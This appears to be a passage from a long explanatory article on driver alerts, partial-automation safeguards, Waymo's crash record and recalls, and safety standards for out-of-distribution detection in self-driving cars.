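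Laboratory research suggests that people respond less to unreliable alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss and colleagues found that about nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, responding to roughly a quarter of alarms when 25 percent were real. About 1 in 77 flags from the crate detector described earlier is real, so a driver who did the same would respond to little more than 1 percent of them.

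False alarms may also do more damage than misses. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) compared an aid that raised too many false alarms with one that missed too many events. The false alarms hurt performance more. They made people slower to act on an alarm and less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent. The second effect would partly protect a driver, who would keep watching when the aid was silent, but then the display would have achieved little. A review by Wickens and Dixon from the same year estimated that an aid with a reliability below about 70 percent is worse than none.

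In a simulator study by Monica Lees and John Lee, *The Influence of Distraction and Driving Context on Driver Response to Imperfect Collision Warning Systems* (2007), false alarms with no visible cause reduced drivers' trust and compliance, while warnings about a real situation that turned out to be harmless increased them. An OOD detector that flags an actual object on the hard shoulder may therefore keep a driver's trust, while one that flags shadows will lose it.

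Designers can also match the strength of a warning to the probability of danger. They can use a faint signal for mild uncertainty and a loud alarm only for probable danger, so that frequent false warnings don't lead drivers to ignore the most important alarm.

### Escalating alerts and lockouts

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated the safeguards in 14 Level 2 systems. One system, Teammate on the Lexus LS, was rated acceptable. Two were rated marginal and 11 poor, including the two Ford systems, both tested on a Mach-E. IIHS noted that software updates could change the scores.

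The ratings require two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. Before 20 seconds have passed, the system must add a third kind or start an emergency slowdown. In one test, a driver looked away while holding a phone-sized foam block in both hands. Teammate began its alerts after 4 seconds and started slowing the car after 16. Seven of the systems didn't give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

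If the driver still doesn't respond, the car should begin slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. Only General Motors' Super Cruise did all of this. Two Genesis systems and one from Lexus took no emergency action.

At 70 mph, a car covers 313 metres in 10 seconds and 1,095 metres in 35. These safeguards can help when a driver has fallen ill or asleep, but they are too slow when a crate comes into view while the driver is reading a message. A lockout is instead a penalty that might discourage the next lapse. The Autopilot study offers limited support for this deterrent effect, since the first few lockouts evidently didn't deter the driver who caused most of them. A lockout also leaves an inattentive person to drive without help.

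BlueCruise met all of IIHS's requirements for attention reminders, but the San Antonio driver still avoided further alerts with glances of 0.4 seconds. The requirements IIHS describes cover how quickly alerts follow once a driver disengages, not how glances add up. The ratings are also based on staged tests of safeguards rather than crash rates, so a better score doesn't establish that a system prevents more crashes. IIHS says there is little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer.

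### Sharing the steering

Another option is to give the driver something to do. With shared steering, which IIHS calls cooperative steering, the driver can adjust the car's position within the lane without turning the system off. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist work this way, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stop steering when the driver turns the wheel.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners of these four makes. The owners watched videos of a car with automation on and said what they would do. When the car was about to pass a pickup and trailer close to the lane line, owners of cars with shared steering were 40 percent less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. When the pickup was weaving, they were 48 percent less likely.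 They were also 26 to 36 percent more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, depending on the scene.

Most owners believed their system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people steer less if they have to keep reactivating the system afterwards. However, the survey recorded what people said they would do, and the owners of different makes may already have differed. Each group included one system that required hands on the wheel and one that allowed hands-free driving, so the difference between hands-on and hands-free systems alone is unlikely to explain the result.

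The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when a system held the centre of the lane less precisely, because they could feel its imperfections. Fridman and colleagues similarly suggest that Autopilot's flaws may have kept people alert. According to the NTSB, though, the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

Both Fords that crashed had shared steering, but neither driver was using it. In the photographs from the monitoring cameras, the San Antonio driver's hands are out of view, and the Philadelphia driver appears to be resting her forearms on the wheel.

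## What crash records and recalls show

A driverless car has no driver whose attention can lapse, so its record on the road reflects how well the software and remote staff perform. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes. Counts of injury crashes leave out such mistakes when nobody is hurt.

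### Fewer injuries over 271 million miles

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on its Safety Impact page. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers covering the same distance would have been in about 1,024 crashes that injured someone. Waymo's cars were in about 183, or 82 percent fewer. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (3, compared with about 58 for human drivers).

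Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, which cover even minor contact. The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. Both sides of the comparison include crashes that were someone else's fault.

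The comparison counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

Roughly 32 percent of injury crashes between human drivers go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to include them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The adjustment can't explain the whole result, because the airbag comparison doesn't use it and shows the same reduction.

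| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total and show the smallest improvement in the table. This category includes crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo car from behind, so if the cars often braked for false alarms, the extra crashes would appear here. The published totals don't separate those crashes from ones in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead, so they don't show whether needless braking contributes to them.

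### Independent checks and criticisms

The main independent study is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covers about 50 million driverless miles. Companies must report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Counting only the crashes that passed this test, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, on a small sample. The study also counts crashes without injuries, so its 68 percent and Waymo's 82 percent measure different things.

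IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Its report says that the federal data "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

Waymo's cars are newer than most, but their age explains little of the difference in injury claims between them and human drivers. In an insurance study of 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. Waymo helped to produce the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

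The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat, but Waymo says nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so it can't calculate their crash rate. Waymo also doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

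Raw crash counts can also overstate risk. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Why the total reveals little about detection

Waymo's crash rate depends on its sensors, detectors, planner, maps, remote staff and choice of roads. It also depends on factors unrelated to unfamiliar objects, such as the cars keeping to the speed limit and having no human driver who could be drunk. Intersection crashes account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided relative to human drivers. Many hazards at intersections are familiar, such as a driver running a red light, and a car could avoid them without an OOD detector.

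If unfamiliar objects and scenes had caused 10 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and a better detector had prevented half of them, the overall reduction in injury crashes would have risen from 82.1 to 82.6 percent. Chance alone could easily move a count of 183 by 27 in either direction, so a difference of five crashes would not be detectable in the total. To measure the detector's effect, Waymo would have to compare two versions of its software that differed only in the detector, probably in simulation or by replaying recorded hazards.

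The total also pools every software release since driverless operation began, so a release that introduced a dangerous fault could run for weeks without visibly changing the average. To match the police records, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. A crash between two drivers swerving around a stopped Waymo car would not count.

### Past the stop arm

In September 2025, Waymo cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car would correctly slow or stop for a bus, then determine that it might be blocking the bus and drive on to make room.

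The release spread to most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its far side. It passed the bus's crossing arm near children who were getting off, according to NHTSA. Waymo first said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, as quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. The recall report gave a different explanation.

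Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said the update had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers" in this area, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

Austin's school district was not convinced that Waymo's updates had fixed the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district had recorded 19 school-bus violations since the start of the school year, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have received the update. But the district counted a 20th citation by 1 December and said Waymo had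 refused to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In January, the remote agent gave the wrong answer about a bus's signals.

NHTSA opened a review of the recall on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but citations miss any violations that nobody records.

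### Into the flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

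Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in May without a permanent fix. It temporarily narrowed their operational design domain, using weather data and maps to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because cars were still driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

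### Between the cones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 incidents from April and May 2026. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs they had not recognised, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the Bay Area cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

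The company stopped freeway rides, recalled 3,871 cars and resumed the rides on 25 June. Its update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. The cars also now slow down when they detect a possible construction zone and no longer need to confirm it first.

The incidents resumed in the autumn, and Waymo's next recall report lists eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The three cars that entered the closure near Burlingame did so on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

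California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". CBS News reported that the department noted the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective action taken after May. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It described the events as "largely isolated incidents" and said that those on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

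It is hard to tell whether the June update helped. There were 13 incidents in about five weeks of spring and 11 in about six weeks of autumn. But by autumn Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin, and its safety page does not list freeway mileage separately, so the rate per mile could have fallen a lot or hardly at all.

On 19 November, Waymo filed the recall for closed lanes, which still had no fix, and another for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a crash on 8 May. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the officer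 was hidden for a time and that Waymo completed the software update for this fault on 6 November.

### Familiar objects, wrong decisions

School buses, water, traffic cones and police officers are all ordinary objects, and in most of these failures the car had recognised the relevant one. It had slowed for the bus, detected the flood and obeyed the officer. A detector that flags unknown objects, even one with perfect recall, would not have helped in those cases, because the car's mistake was in deciding what to do next.

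The school-bus fault is the clearest example because the same scene was safe under one software release and unsafe under the next. Comparing the scene with the training images could not have revealed that difference. A check on the car's plan might have caught the fault, such as a simple rule against passing a bus while its stop arm is out, whatever the software predicts about being in the way. In the case of the officer, the car needed to retain an instruction after the officer had disappeared from view, and no single image contains that information.

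The closed freeways are better candidates for OOD detection. In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the closure signs, and at least some of the Bay Area cars may not have recognised the construction zone. Individual cones are familiar, but the training data may have included few examples of a row of cones across an open-looking lane. A detector that scores each object separately would probably rate every cone as normal, while one that scores the layout of the whole scene might flag the row. Slowing down would then be sensible.

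Some of these scenes may count as OOD under the broad definition, but this is a guess because the recall reports don't describe the training data. If the failures happened because the training data included too few closures, retraining on recorded ones could help as much as a detector.

A software fault can also affect a whole fleet at once, unlike a human mistake. In its reports, Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect, and seven of them entered construction lanes on a single day. Human drivers pass school buses illegally too, but they don't all start doing so at the same time. The advantage of shared software is that one good correction can fix every car.

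### Three divided by the number of miles

Some events are so rare that even a large fleet may never have recorded one. Statisticians can still put a limit on how common they are. If an event happens at an average rate of λ per mile, and independently each time, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

P(0) = e^(−λn)

This falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without the event, the upper limit on the rate, with 95 percent confidence, is

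λ ≤ 3/n

A fleet that drives 3 million miles without hitting a crate could still, on this evidence, hit one every million miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to compare its death rate with that of human drivers in the United States, which was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. If deaths did occur, measuring the rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

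Waymo's 271.3 million miles come very close to Kalra and Paddock's lower figure, but the company does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result. Its data imply three crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were. Either way, the data can't yet show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, although the drop in serious injuries makes it likely. The comparison is also rough, because Kalra and Paddock's figure counts deaths on all roads, including freeways.

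None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision, but so few cases are weak evidence that such mistakes are safe. The exact calculation, which is better than 3/n for a sample this small, gives an upper limit of 24 percent on the chance that the next car to enter a closed lane hits a worker or a vehicle. The true chance may be far lower. The calculation also assumes independent cases, which does not hold for cars that followed each other into the same closure.

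Software updates weaken the evidence further because the formula assumes a constant rate. The August 2025 release, for example, introduced a fault that could not have appeared in earlier miles. Waymo's fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week. At that pace, a single release would need more than two and a half years to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would have replaced it long before then.

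### What safety standards ask for

Since no company can drive enough miles to test each release this way, safety standards call for other evidence. *ISO 21448* (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) explains that this concerns harm from a system's inadequate design or performance, rather than from conventional safety problems such as a broken part. All of the Waymo failures above were problems of design or performance. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to danger.

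| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A red light in clear view | Flooded roads, once Waymo had seen a car drive into one |
| Unknown | A strange billboard that every car passes safely | The school-bus fault before Waymo discovered it |

Developers have to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. They deal with known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it drives, as Waymo did with floods. Testing and road data turn unknown hazards into known ones. An OOD detector can help with hazards that remain unknown by making the car slow down for something no engineer anticipated. But a hazard can be unknown to the developer without being OOD, because OOD depends on what the model has learned. Waymo did not know about the school-bus fault, for example, although school buses themselves were not OOD for its cars.

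*UL 4600* (2020), an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard lists what the argument must address and leaves the developer to justify the answers, without setting a pass mark or a number of test miles. Waymo also uses a safety case, and says that its crash statistics are a later check on it and do not by themselves establish that the cars are safe enough.

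Hodge and colleagues write that OOD detection can support a safety case before training by exposing gaps between the data and the ODD. On the road, it can check whether the safety case's assumptions still hold and record when they don't. They insist that developers set a measurable requirement for the detector, specifying a false positive rate at a given recall, because nobody can test a demand for "a robust OOD detector".

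A hypothetical example shows how demanding such a requirement could be. Suppose a car meets a dangerous unfamiliar object once every million miles, and the safety case allows one unhandled object per 100 million miles. The car must then handle 99 percent of these objects. If it responds well to 99.5 percent of the objects it flags, the detector needs a recall of 99.5 percent. At the 95 percent recall used in most benchmarks, the car would leave one object unhandled about every 18 million miles.

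By the 3/n rule, a system must detect 600 such objects without a miss to show that its miss rate is below 0.5 percent. Encountering that many would take 600 million miles of ordinary driving, so the developer would have to rely on staged tests, simulation and recordings. Engineers can replay the recordings for every new release. The weak point of the argument is that those 600 objects may not resemble the ones the cars will meet.

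Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the driving model from separate ones placed around it. A built-in detector needs less computation, but its performance is closely tied to the model it is supposed to check. A separate detector is more independent and can also learn to catch familiar inputs that the model gets wrong, though it often works with only one model.

In a safety case, the developer must also explain what it will do when road data contradict the case. Waymo's monitoring found the first known school-bus event on 22 September 2025, its engineers identified the cause in October, and the correction began to reach cars on 5 November, 44 days after the event. Logging unfamiliar scenes would probably not have shortened the delay, because the buses looked normal. Counting how often cars moved off while a stop arm was still out could have revealed the problem sooner.
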